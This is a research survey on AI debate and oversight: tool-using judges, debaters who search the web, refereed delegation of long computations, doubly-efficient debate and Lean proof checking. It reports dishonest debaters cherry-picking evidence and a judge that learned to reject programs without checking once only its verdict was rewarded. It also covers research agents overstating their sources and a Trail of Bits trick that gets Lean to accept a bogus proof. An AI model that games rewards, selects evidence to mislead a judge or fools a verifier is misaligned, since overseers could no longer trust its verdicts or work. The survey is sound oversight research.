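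Suppose a problem says that Mia sold 12 cakes on Monday, 4 more than on Sunday, and asks for the total. The correct reading gives 8 cakes on Sunday and 12 + 8 = 20 in total, while a mistaken reading gives 16 on Sunday and 12 + 16 = 28 in total. A calculator confirms both sums. The prompt also encouraged debaters to find "a plausible interpretation of the question" that would make their answer right. With a calculator, the debaters argued about the meaning of a sentence instead of the arithmetic, and giving the judge a calculator would not have settled that dispute.

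### Judges that run code without a debate

Other researchers have given tools to the judge and left out the debaters. Their experiments show how much a judge gains from running checks on its own and where it still needs help.

Tools can make a judge much more accurate when it would otherwise rely on appearances. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave AI judges web search and code execution. For each of 310 hard programming problems, the judge chose between a correct program and a failing one written by GPT-4. A strong judge without tools picked the correct program only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance, perhaps because models tend to favour writing that resembles their own. With tools, it was right 72% of the time.

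The same tools helped much less on other tasks. For long factual answers, they raised the accuracy of a judge with a very simple prompt from 63% to 81%, but a more detailed prompt raised the same model to 78% without tools, and adding tools brought it only to 80%. On hard mathematics, the judge with the detailed prompt did better without tools than any of the judges that had them. On simple programming problems, where judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9%. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts and found that the judge had chosen the wrong tool in nine of them.

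A judge may also use the tool poorly. In their paper on the tool-using judge TIR-Judge (ICLR 2026), Xu and colleagues first gave code execution to the small open model Qwen3-8B without further training. Its accuracy at choosing the better of two answers barely changed on one set of reasoning tasks (65.5% to 65.7%) and fell on a test of whether answers follow instructions (61.3% to 52.5%). After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and error-free code, the same model reached 75.7% and 68.9%. A more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained about three points on the reasoning tasks from the tool alone, so more capable models may already have some of the skill that Qwen3-8B gained from training.

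In one example, a user wants a letter entirely in capitals that contains the letter O at least 40 times. The untrained model, without the tool, counted 23 Os in the first letter and 20 in the second, then said the second had more. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of code, which counted 58 and 60. The code also showed that the second letter was not all in capitals, so the judge correctly chose the first.

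Xu and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data with code execution switched off, to separate the effect of the tool from that of the training. The judge with the tool was better at reasoning and at checking instructions, but slightly worse at judging conversation and safety. TIR-Judge beat comparable judges that reasoned only in text by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and up to 7.7% when comparing two.

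In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called ARBITER to find inputs that make programs fail. ARBITER reads a programming-contest problem and a program that attempts to solve it, runs its own tests, and accepts or rejects the program. If it rejects the program for any reason other than a failure to compile, it must also supply an input that makes the program fail. Software then checks that the problem allows this input and that the program fails on it.

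The reward depended mainly on that evidence. Correctly rejecting a program earned 0.05 out of 1, while providing an input that broke it earned 0.75. An earlier version rewarded only the verdict, and since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model learned to reject programs without checking them. Its tool calls fell from about five per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on a balanced set of problems stayed below 60%.

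ARBITER's base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, found a breaking input for 16% of faulty programs without tools and 41% with them. Training raised this to 63%. On 900 contest programs, a third of them correct, its verdicts were right about 65% of the time without tools, 71% with tools and 87% after training. Rejecting every program would have been right about 67% of the time, so the untrained model gained little from being able to run code. Claude Opus 4.8 found breaking inputs for 76% of the faulty programs without running any code, so tools narrowed the gap between the weak judge and a strong model but did not close it.

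Failing to find an input that breaks a program does not prove the program correct, so Deng and colleagues had to reward correct acceptances without any supporting evidence.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked how well weak reviewers would do if given the decisive test result. The reviewers assessed changes that GPT-5.4 had made to real software. In one case, GPT-5.4 added a check that was supposed to reject any value other than true or false, but the check let the number 1 through because Python treats 1 as equal to true. The change looks sensible when read, but running it with the value 1 exposes the fault.

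Organising the evidence without checking it made reviewers more suspicious of everything. In a set of 32 cases, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty changes but also rejected 86% of the good ones. When Guo and colleagues added results from the official tests, five of six reviewers caught more faults and rejected fewer good changes. Two of them judged all 122 remaining cases correctly, though this is less impressive because the same tests defined which changes counted as correct. Weak reviewers can therefore use a decisive result, but they don't always do so, since the other four still misjudged some cases.

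Performance fell sharply without the official tests. Guo and colleagues had a model write new tests and kept only those that failed on the software before the change, since a test that already passed could not show that the change had fixed anything. They combined these with automatic checks for errors introduced by the change. On GPT-5.4's work, this procedure caught 76% of faulty changes but also rejected 66% of good ones. Rejecting about 70% of all changes at random would have worked nearly as well.

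Breaking a verdict into small claims does not help if nothing independent checks them. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, tested a system in which one AI agent forms an opinion of a program, a second turns it into a list of claims, and a third checks each claim by reading the program again. No agent runs any code. The system picked the correct program out of two only 20.7% of the time, mostly because it kept declaring ties. The same model, asked directly, was right 73.4% of the time. In about three quarters of the comparisons, the system had asked the same questions about both programs, so the answers gave no basis for choosing between them.

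*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could tell if AI agents had succeeded at 155 tasks, such as searching the web, changing databases and editing office documents. Some judges saw only a record of what the agent had done, while others could also search the web or inspect the resulting files. Judges were graded by F1 score, which combines how many of the real successes a judge recognises with how often it is right when it reports one. Access to tools raised the average score by 0.13, but only to 0.72 out of 1.

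### The experiment that is still missing

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have had a judge run code submitted by opposing debaters. In the closest recent work, the judge in Elasky and colleagues' programming debates follows the critic's checks by reading them, and the judge's prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* rules out all tools.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes debate and code execution in separate systems. One system stages arguments between a plaintiff and a defendant before reaching a legal decision, and another has verifiers that call Python while they check a solution. In the survey's comparison of tool-using and multi-agent judges, the gains were uneven, so combining the two would not guarantee an improvement.

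A useful experiment would need questions that one obvious run cannot settle, such as whether a program works for every permitted input, rather than what a function returns for 8. The judge should have the same tool and number of runs with and without debaters. Otherwise, better verdicts might come from the tool alone.

ARBITER and the software reviewers both had trouble finding a decisive test. Debaters could help, because a critic trained to win has a strong incentive to look for one. But the critic might also miss it, or the other side might use up the judge's runs by proposing many harmless tests. Comparing the two sets of verdicts would show which effect is larger.

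## Does letting debaters retrieve documents help the judge reach the truth?

In the quotation experiments, both debaters quoted from the same short text, and that text was enough to answer the question. A debater who searches the web chooses what to look for in a collection too large for anyone to read. If one debater searches for a drug's benefits and the other for its side effects, they will find different pages, all of them genuine. The pages may also be wrong, out of date or written to sell something.

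*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated fact-checker that had to assess the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. It had found a recent source that supported the claim and an older one that gave a figure of 36% for 2008, both of which would have passed a quotation check. It relied on the older source and rejected the claim.

Two debaters with different search engines could enter the same query and see different evidence. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The search engines behind these chatbots returned only about 5 to 14 pages per query on average, and the websites that appeared most often differed between them. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's.

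### Three checks on a retrieved document

Before relying on a cited document, a judge needs to know whether it exists, whether it supports the claim it is cited for, and whether its contents are accurate.

Software can usually check whether a document exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten AI systems cited as sources. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links were dead. The researchers counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it, and 3% to 13% of all links met that test. When three newer models could run a link checker on their own answers, dead links fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the same checker had already flagged. In a debate, the judge's tool could run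 this check, so it would not depend on the debater's skill. Paywalls and blocks on automated visitors still left 10% to 20% of the links unresolved.

Working links are much more common than links that fully support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) put unsolved biomedical research questions to AI models and audited the papers they cited. Among DeepSeek-V4's citations of real papers, 41% fully supported the claim, 46% partly supported it and 13% did not support it. For Qwen3.6, the figures were 30%, 50% and 20%. An AI judge estimated these figures from titles and abstracts alone, so the full text of some papers may contain the missing support.

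Other recent studies also found substantial error rates. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited AI search engines and research agents and found that 40% to 80% of citations were accurate. Amani and colleagues found that at least 15% to 20% of claims in the chatbot conversations they studied had no support in any page the search returned. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that only 51.5% of statements by early AI search engines had full support, a figure that *Verified Misguidance* (2026) still cites. The studies define support differently, so they do not show how much citations have improved since 2023.

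A model can also cite a passage that was not the source of its statement. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model cited a passage was separable from whether its statement came from that passage.

Even a citation that supports a claim can leave out evidence against it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) gives an example from image generation. An AI-written report favoured models that build an image from tokens, much as language models build sentences from words, over models based on Stable Diffusion. It cited the paper on Emu3, a token-based model. In that paper, human raters preferred Emu3 to a Stable Diffusion model, but Emu3 scored lower on an automatic test.

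To measure how often this happens, Singha Roy and colleagues had an AI judge compare the conclusions of AI-written reports with all the documents each report cited. On one set of research questions, the judge found material overstatement in 27% of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% by Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% by Gemini Deep Research. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement, so the true rates may be much lower. Part of the cause is that the systems rarely read their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and for the rest they mostly worked from search results.

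Finding a document again doesn't show that it is right, which is the hardest thing to establish. For example, GopherCite's answer about Red Bull and wings cited a real article that supported it. Support is still some guide to truth. In the ChatGPT conversations, claims supported by their own citations averaged 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 2.84 for claims that no retrieved page supported. Amani and colleagues also found that chatbots tended to cite the more popular websites among their search results, which are not necessarily more accurate.

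### Tool-MAD gives each debater a different source

Several fact-checking systems already combine search with what their designers call multi-agent debate. The term usually means that several AI agents discuss a question to improve the answer, which is looser than a contest in which debaters are rewarded for winning.

In *Tool-MAD*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a system with two debaters and a judge. One debater retrieves passages from a stored collection of Wikipedia articles, and the other searches the live web. Each receives the three most relevant documents per query and decides whether they support the claim, refute it or provide too little information.

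In the first round, each debater writes a query from the claim alone. In later rounds, it sees the other debater's previous answer and can keep or change its query. For a claim about who owns the *Trinidad and Tobago Guardian*, the first query was about the newspaper's ownership history and retrieved only part of the answer. A later query about how Guardian Media Limited was related to a company called ANSA McAL retrieved documents describing the chain of ownership, and the system accepted the claim.

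After every round, the system gives each answer two scores. For faithfulness, a language model splits the answer into statements and checks each one against the documents that the debater retrieved:

faithfulness = supported statements ÷ all statements

An answer scores 0.8 if four of its five statements are supported. To score answer relevance, a language model writes questions that the answer could fit, and software measures how close they are in meaning to the original question.

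The debate ends early if the debaters agree and both clear the thresholds of 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance. Otherwise it continues for up to three rounds. The judge then reads the whole exchange and each debater's average scores, and gives a verdict. The judge is told in its prompt that a higher score means "better alignment and greater reliability".

That instruction would be risky if a debater were dishonest. Faithfulness measures only whether the debater's own documents support its answer, so a debater that finds a false page and repeats it accurately can score 1.0. The prompt encourages the judge to treat a high score as if it also showed that the documents are right.

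Jeong and colleagues tested Tool-MAD on 200 claims from each of four fact-checking datasets. With GPT-4o mini as the model, it classified 73.0% correctly on FEVER, 71.5% on FEVEROUS, 77.5% on FAVIQ and 62.0% on AVeriTeC. Its average was 71.0%, compared with 47.0% for the same model answering alone. MADKE, a rival system that collects its documents before the debate and never updates them, averaged 68.0%. On each dataset, MADKE's score lies within or at the edge of Tool-MAD's 95% confidence interval, so Tool-MAD's lead over MADKE could be due to chance. With Llama 3.3 70B, that lead was much larger, 74.0% to 56.5%.

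They also took tools away from the debaters, again using GPT-4o mini. Averaging the scores on the four datasets gives:

| One debater has | The other has | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | No tool | 51.8% |
| Web search | No tool | 55.1% |
| Wikipedia | No tool | 61.1% |
| Web search | Web search | 62.9% |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| Wikipedia | Web search | 71.0% |

Giving the debaters tools raised accuracy by 19 points. About eight of those points came from giving them different tools, which provided access to two collections. Letting them revise their queries in response to the opponent's arguments added much less, at most 2.5 points on any dataset and nothing on FAVIQ.

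The experiment does not show how much the debate contributed, because it did not test a single model with documents from both sources. Accuracy on FEVER rose between the first round and the third, but each round also added documents.

One result counted as an error in this test may be correct. The web debater found that a police chief in Fort Myers had recently died and concluded that a claim about the police department was no longer true. The dataset's older label still marked the claim as true. When debaters can search the live web, their evidence may be more recent than the labels used to score the debate.

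### Three other designs

DebateCV, the system in *Debating Truth*, comes closer to a real contest because it assigns one debater to support a claim and the other to refute it, and a moderator gives the verdict. The experimenters chose or retrieved the documents beforehand and gave both debaters the same ones, so neither debater searches.

On 500 AVeriTeC claims with retrieved documents, DebateCV was right 57.4% of the time with GPT-4o as the moderator. A single GPT-4o scored 52.2%, and two agents that cooperated instead of arguing scored 57.0%, so debate was barely more accurate than cooperation. He et al. then trained a small Llama model as the moderator, using debates about claims with known answers. It reached 72.0%, compared with 70.2% for a version of the same model trained to check claims without a debate. Better documents made a bigger difference, as the trained moderator reached 83.4%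 with the evidence that human fact-checkers had used.

The debaters sometimes helped most by revealing an ambiguity. For example, one claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. A single model found the date 27 October in some of the documents and reported conflicting evidence. In the debate, the opposing debater argued that "confirmed" could mean the day she took up her duties. The moderator identified the claim as being about the confirmation vote and accepted the claim.

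*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel instead of two sides. One agent splits a long answer into small factual claims. Three evaluators, playing roles such as critic, news author and scientist, then discuss each claim and vote. They can search when unsure, and all three can read whatever any of them finds. With GPT-4o mini, MAD-Fact had or tied for the best F1 score in eight of ten comparisons with two single-agent fact-checkers.

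Both search and discussion helped the system catch false claims. On the FacToolQA dataset, its F1 score for false claims was 0.67 with both, 0.61 without further discussion and 0.48 without search. The dataset contained only 56 false claims, so these differences are imprecise. When Ning and colleagues let the panel stop as soon as all three evaluators agreed, the evaluators sometimes agreed on a mistake early and had no chance to correct it.

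In *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present DRAG, a system in which agents debate the search queries and then the answer. In the first debate, a proponent defends the current queries, a challenger proposes changes and a judge chooses between them. In the second, the proponent receives the retrieved documents, but the challenger has to rely on what the model learned in training. This difference is meant to stop both from accepting a bad document.

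On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, DRAG's answers exactly matched the reference answer 28.8% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method and 14.8% for ordinary retrieval. On NQ, a set of simpler questions, DRAG did slightly worse than ordinary retrieval (36.8% against 38.2%).

Nearly all of the gain on the harder questions came from debating the answer. Debating the queries alone raised accuracy from 14.8% to 16.0%, while debating the answer alone raised it to 26.0%. The final set averaged 1.17 queries per question, so the challenger seldom added a search. For a question about whom the character Fez marries in a television comedy, the retrieved documents already contained the answer. The proponent misread the relevant document and named a girlfriend, and the challenger named someone else from memory. On a second reading, the proponent noticed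 the sentence about Fez's marriage to Laurie Forman, and the challenger accepted that answer.

### Would an opponent expose cherry-picked sources?

None of these four systems trains a debater to win with a false answer. Tool-MAD's prompt tells both debaters to reach a consensus. MAD-Fact's evaluators try to correct one another, and Ning and colleagues list adding deliberately wrong viewpoints as future work. DRAG's challenger starts with less information than the proponent but has no false answer to defend. DebateCV does make one side defend a wrong position whenever a claim is clearly true or false, but both sides hold the same documents, so neither can hide one from the other, and it trains only the moderator. The results are evidence that search and discussion can improve accuracy among agents that are mostly trying to get the answer right, but a dishonest expert who searches for misleading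 evidence is a harder problem.

AI systems that search alone often present only one side of a disputed question, which is a good reason to want an opponent. *DeepTRACE* found that GPT-5's research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of debate-style questions, and Copilot's did so for 94.8%. More citations can make this worse because, as *Verified Misguidance* notes, people find an answer with more citations more credible whether or not the citations support it.

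Singha Roy and colleagues provide some encouraging evidence from a method that uses one agent to find passages supporting a report's conclusions and a "skeptic agent" to find passages that limit or contradict them. When Claude Sonnet 5 revised its reports using these passages, its scores on an expert-written marking scheme rose by 12.0 points, compared with 1.1 points when it revised without them. Some of that gain may have come from the supporting passages rather than the skeptic's. The skeptic also searched only the documents that the report already cited, whereas an opponent in a debate would need to search more widely, because a debater that cherry-picks will leave out the most damaging documents.

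Finding a contrary document may still not be enough. Suppose 20 sound trials have tested a drug, and 3 found a benefit while 17 found none. A debater cites the 3 favourable trials. They exist, their results are accurate, and they support the claim that trials have found a benefit. If the rules limit each debater to 3 citations, the judge sees 3 trials on each side, even though the full evidence is 17 to 3 against a benefit.

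The opponent would do better to cite a review of all 20 trials, or to ask the judge's tool to pick three at random from a complete register. The chance that all three would be favourable is:

3/20 × 2/19 × 1/18 = 1/1,140

That is less than 0.1%, so a random draw would almost certainly expose the selection. But drawing at random requires a complete list of the relevant evidence, which nobody has made for most questions on the open web.

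Search also helps a dishonest debater attack a true claim. Almost any well-supported claim has a page that contradicts it, and the debater may only need to make the judge unsure. DebateCV's results suggest that this is a real risk. Before training, its Llama moderator wrongly reported conflicting evidence in 26.2% of cases, about twice the rate of the same model working alone (12.6%). DebateCV suggests that the moderator was trying to avoid contradicting either debater. Training reduced the rate to 1.5%, so a judge can learn to make this error less often, at least against debaters that have not been trained to exploit it.

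### What a proper test would need

A direct test would reward one debater for persuading the judge of a false answer and let both debaters search a large collection of documents. The collection should be a fixed copy, so that pages don't change during the experiment. It should include the kinds of misleading pages that people actually publish, but not articles that simply give the answer. Documents planted to fool the debaters are a separate problem.

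The most informative experiment would compare debates where both debaters can search with debates where only the dishonest debater can. If the judge does no better when the honest debater can search, then we can't rely on an opponent to expose cherry-picking in that setting. As with code execution, the experiment should also test a judge who has the same tool but no debaters, and a consultancy with search.

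*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater assigned a false answer is lying only if it believes that answer is false. The experimenters should therefore ask the debaters for their own answers first. They should also record the judge's answer before the debate, since Carro and colleagues warn that accuracy afterward may partly reflect what the judge already knew.

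To find where a debate went wrong, experimenters would need to look at more than the final verdict. For medical questions, they could use published reviews to list the relevant trials in advance, then check which ones the dishonest debater left out, whether the opponent found them, and whether the judge changed its mind after seeing them. An opponent that misses the trials needs better search, and a judge that ignores them needs better training or clearer evidence. Repeating the test as both debaters train would show whether the honest one keeps up as the dishonest one gets better at choosing its sources.

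## Can a judge check a computation or proof too long to read?

A judge can rerun a short program or read a retrieved page, but some evidence is too big to check in full. A computation may need weeks on hardware the judge doesn't have, and a proof may run to millions of lines. Even then, the judge can sometimes reach a reliable verdict after looking at a very small part of the evidence.

### Halving a dispute until one step is left

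The basic method for checking long computations is older than AI debate. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a client who rents computing power from several cloud companies, trusts none of them, and gives them all the same program. If their results differ, the client acts as a referee, so the method is called refereed delegation.

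Suppose a program adds up a million payments, one per step. Alice reports a total of 5,312,480 and Bob reports 5,312,490. The judge repeatedly halves the range of steps in dispute, as in the prime-counting debate. If the two running totals match after 500,000 payments, the judge searches the second half, and otherwise the first. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, about 20 halvings reduce a million steps to one.

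At that point Alice and Bob agree that the total before payment number 731,204 was 3,884,102, but Alice says it was 3,884,142 afterwards and Bob says 3,884,152. The judge looks up the payment, which is 40, and rules for Alice.

Refereed delegation works for any deterministic program, meaning one that always takes the same steps on the same input. With a nondeterministic program, two honest parties could get different results, and the judge would wrongly blame one of them.

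Alice and Bob must also commit to their intermediate results, so that neither can change an earlier answer as the questions narrow the search for the false step. In the example, they commit by stating a running total. A real program's state may fill gigabytes of memory, so each party instead sends a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole state. Finding two different states with the same hash is practically impossible, so neither party can later switch to a different state.

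Finally, at least one party has to be honest. If Alice and Bob report the same wrong total, the judge has no dispute to investigate. If they report different wrong totals, the judge catches one of them and accepts the other's wrong answer. This is a fairly weak requirement, because a majority vote among several companies would need most of them to be honest. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and found it practical on commercial clouds.

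### Disputes about neural networks

A client can't repeat the training of a large neural network. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to this kind of computation. The referee first finds the training step where two parties' results diverge, then the first operation within that step where they differ, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee runs only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

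The parties save checkpoints at intervals instead of storing every intermediate state. If they disagree, they rerun the disputed interval and save checkpoints more often. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training.

A cryptographic proof would let the client trust a single company, but producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Arun and colleagues put the total computation for their method at less than ten times the original, even though two parties each have to run the whole program.

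Determinism is hard to achieve here because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps four significant digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from the left, it rounds 1000.4 down to 1000 twice and gets 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000.8, which rounds to 1001. Different chips add in different orders, so honest parties can get different results from the same computation.

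Verde uses a software library that makes every chip add in the same order. The library added about 60% to the running time of a language model with a billion parameters on an A100, a powerful Nvidia chip. On the smaller T4 chip, training the same model took nearly five times as long with the library as without it.

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, allow small differences instead. They measured how much honest results vary between chips for each operation, and a party can start a dispute only if the difference exceeds that variation. This added 0.3% to the response time of one language model, Qwen3-8B. None of their simulated attacks changed a model's output while staying within the measured limits. Looser limits, calculated from the theory of rounding, let up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeed. But applying the measured limits to the last disputed operation requires a vote by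 a committee whose members are mostly honest, so this design loses part of the advantage over majority voting.

The same arrangement can test a model's properties, as well as whether someone ran it correctly. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), two competing parties, one of them honest, help a weak judge check such properties when the judge can only query the model.

### When some of the steps are human judgments

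Refereed delegation can show what a program outputs, but much of the work people want from AI can't be reduced to a program. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of a legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, only people can judge whether a passage is right, and nobody has time to read every draft an AI system produces in training.

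They treat such a task as a long procedure that sometimes consults an oracle. The oracle stands for human judgment, but it can also be a search result, a sensor reading or the output of another program, so their theory covers tool checks too. In its simplest form, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down every step, including the answer she expects from the oracle each time.
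2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the few earlier entries it depends on. If the step is a calculation, the judge repeats it. If it is a human judgment, the judge asks a person.
4. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, her record must contain a first wrong step. Bob can find it by carrying out the procedure himself and comparing the two records. If all her steps are right, he has no wrong step to point to, however much computing power he has.

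In slides for a talk on the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a debate that ends with the judge running code. One debater claims to be able to reverse the one-way function that Bitcoin relies on, using a method described in meaningless jargon. The opponent supplies test inputs and predicts that the algorithm will fail on one of them or take over an hour. The debater hands over the code, and the judge runs it and sees that it doesn't work, without having to understand the jargon.

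"Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts with limited computing power. In the 2018 theory, an honest debater might have needed to search through every possible solution to a problem in order to win. The new theorems put limits on the work involved. Let T be the number of steps in the procedure and l the length of a question to the oracle. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds are:

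| | Oracle always gives the same answer | Oracle's answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's work | T log T | K² T log T |
| Dishonest debater's work | No limit | No limit |
| Judge's own work | l log T | K² + l log T |
| Questions to the oracle | A fixed number | K² |
| Honest debater wins | Always | At least 60% of the time |

For a procedure with a million steps, log T is about 20, so the honest debater does roughly 20 times as much work as solving the problem alone would take. The number of questions people are asked is the same whether the procedure has a thousand steps or a billion.

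The right-hand column is more realistic, because people disagree. Here Alice states the probability that a person would give a particular answer, and K measures how much small errors in these probabilities can affect the result. If each is off by up to one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K points. Suppose the procedure asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question. One wrong entry hardly changes the percentage who said yes, but it always changes whether the number of yeses is odd or even. The bounds are useful only for procedures whose results, like the percentage, change little when there are small errors.

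Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves a study out of the review, stating a 75% probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob objects, so the judge puts the question to a sample of people. Alice wins if close to 75% of them see a flaw, and Bob wins otherwise. The judge doesn't need to look at any other study.

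A 60% chance of winning is enough because the judge can repeat the debate. Over 101 independent runs, the honest debater would win a majority about 98% of the time.

A "fixed number" of questions can still be enormous. With K = 1, the protocol as printed takes about 20 million answers to the disputed question, far too many to collect for one study about caffeine, because the judge has to detect an error of less than a fifth of a percentage point in Alice's estimate. The theorem is important because it shows how the work required grows with the length of the task, but a practical version would have to use much rougher estimates.

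The theory also assumes that the debaters can predict human answers accurately, and that the honest debater can write out the whole procedure in steps that people could check given enough time. If most people share a misconception about the disputed step, asking more of them won't help. The slides list such biases as a problem for future work.

### When even the honest debater can't check everything

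Suppose Alice supports a claim with 99 smaller claims, each of those with 99 more, and each of those with another 99. The lowest level then has 970,299 claims. Bob may know that her conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false claim it rests on. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a protocol in which Bob picks claims at random and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice isn't allowed to use an argument that a few errors could overturn.

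They explain it with a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 are and do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one she is wrong about. If they repeat the debate ten times, he has about a 94% chance of catching her at least once.

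If Alice says that only 50 papers meet the test, a single false one is enough to overturn her conclusion, and Bob may have only a 2% chance of picking it. The rules let him win by showing that her argument is too fragile, even if she is telling the truth about all 50. An honest Alice therefore has to find a less fragile argument. Like any random draw of evidence, this one also needs a complete list of the papers.

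The measure of fragility is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. In this protocol, Bob's chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρ at each level, so it is about 4 when Alice claims 66 papers and 50 when she claims 50. Over d levels, his chance of arriving at a false claim that the judge can check directly is at least:

(1/ρ)^d

For three levels with ρ = 4, Bob has a 1/64 chance of catching Alice in each run, so about 190 runs give him a 95% chance of catching her. Each run ends with one human judgment, so this takes about 190 judgments, compared with 970,299 to check everything.

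A 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, already worked for the same kinds of problem, but its guarantee held only on average over many questions. It also relied on Bob finding a strategy suited to the particular way Alice was lying. The new protocol's guarantee holds for each question, and the honest strategy is best whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. A substantial improvement would require a further assumption about how people judge.

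Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They show how a single untrusted system can prove its result to a judge without Bob, provided the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers changed. If that fraction is 1%, the judge needs on the order of 100 answers. Their method requires an exact procedure fixed in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice break up the claim as she goes. It also can't be extended to procedures whose result depends on every answer, because a judge with only one system to question would have to check them all.

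### What a proof assistant checks

A single false step can invalidate a mathematical proof. If a proof uses 30,000 smaller theorems and one of them is false, checking one at random has a 1 in 30,000 chance of finding it. The judge therefore needs every step checked, and a proof assistant can do that because none of the steps require human judgment.

The proof assistant Lean has a formal language for writing theorems and their proofs. A program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that users don't have to trust the software that produced a proof, however complicated it is, because the kernel still checks its output. A judge doesn't have to trust an AI debater that writes a proof either, because the debater can't make a bad proof pass by being persuasive.

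Lean can now check some of the longest proofs in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, experts had been checking Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took another year to repair. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days. It contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, far more than any judge could read.

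The platform that the agents used had checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it relied on were true. Two theorems that rely on each other can both pass this check even if neither has been proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the team rechecked the proof by recompiling every theorem outside the platform and then building the whole proof as a single project. They also ran the proof through a second kernel written independently in another programming language. A full build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores, which is long for a tool check but very short compared with months of work by experts.

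New mathematics can also come with a machine-checked proof. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Lean had checked the result.

### What the judge still has to trust

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to trick the system. It puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious category. Proofs written by a debater trained to win belong in the same category.

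When the author is honest, the check mark that Lean's editor shows beside a theorem is enough, but a malicious author can get that mark for nonsense. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which gets the mark with a few lines of code. Lean can speed up a calculation by running it as ordinary compiled code and trusting the result. For one operation on text, the compiled code and Lean's own logic gave different answers. The two answers contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms exposes the trick, because the list includes an extra axiom for the compiled calculation.

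For proofs from an untrusted source, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The judge writes the theorem in one file, and the other party submits a proof in another. Comparator checks that both files state exactly the same theorem, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernels accept it. In its strictest mode, it uses several independently written kernels.

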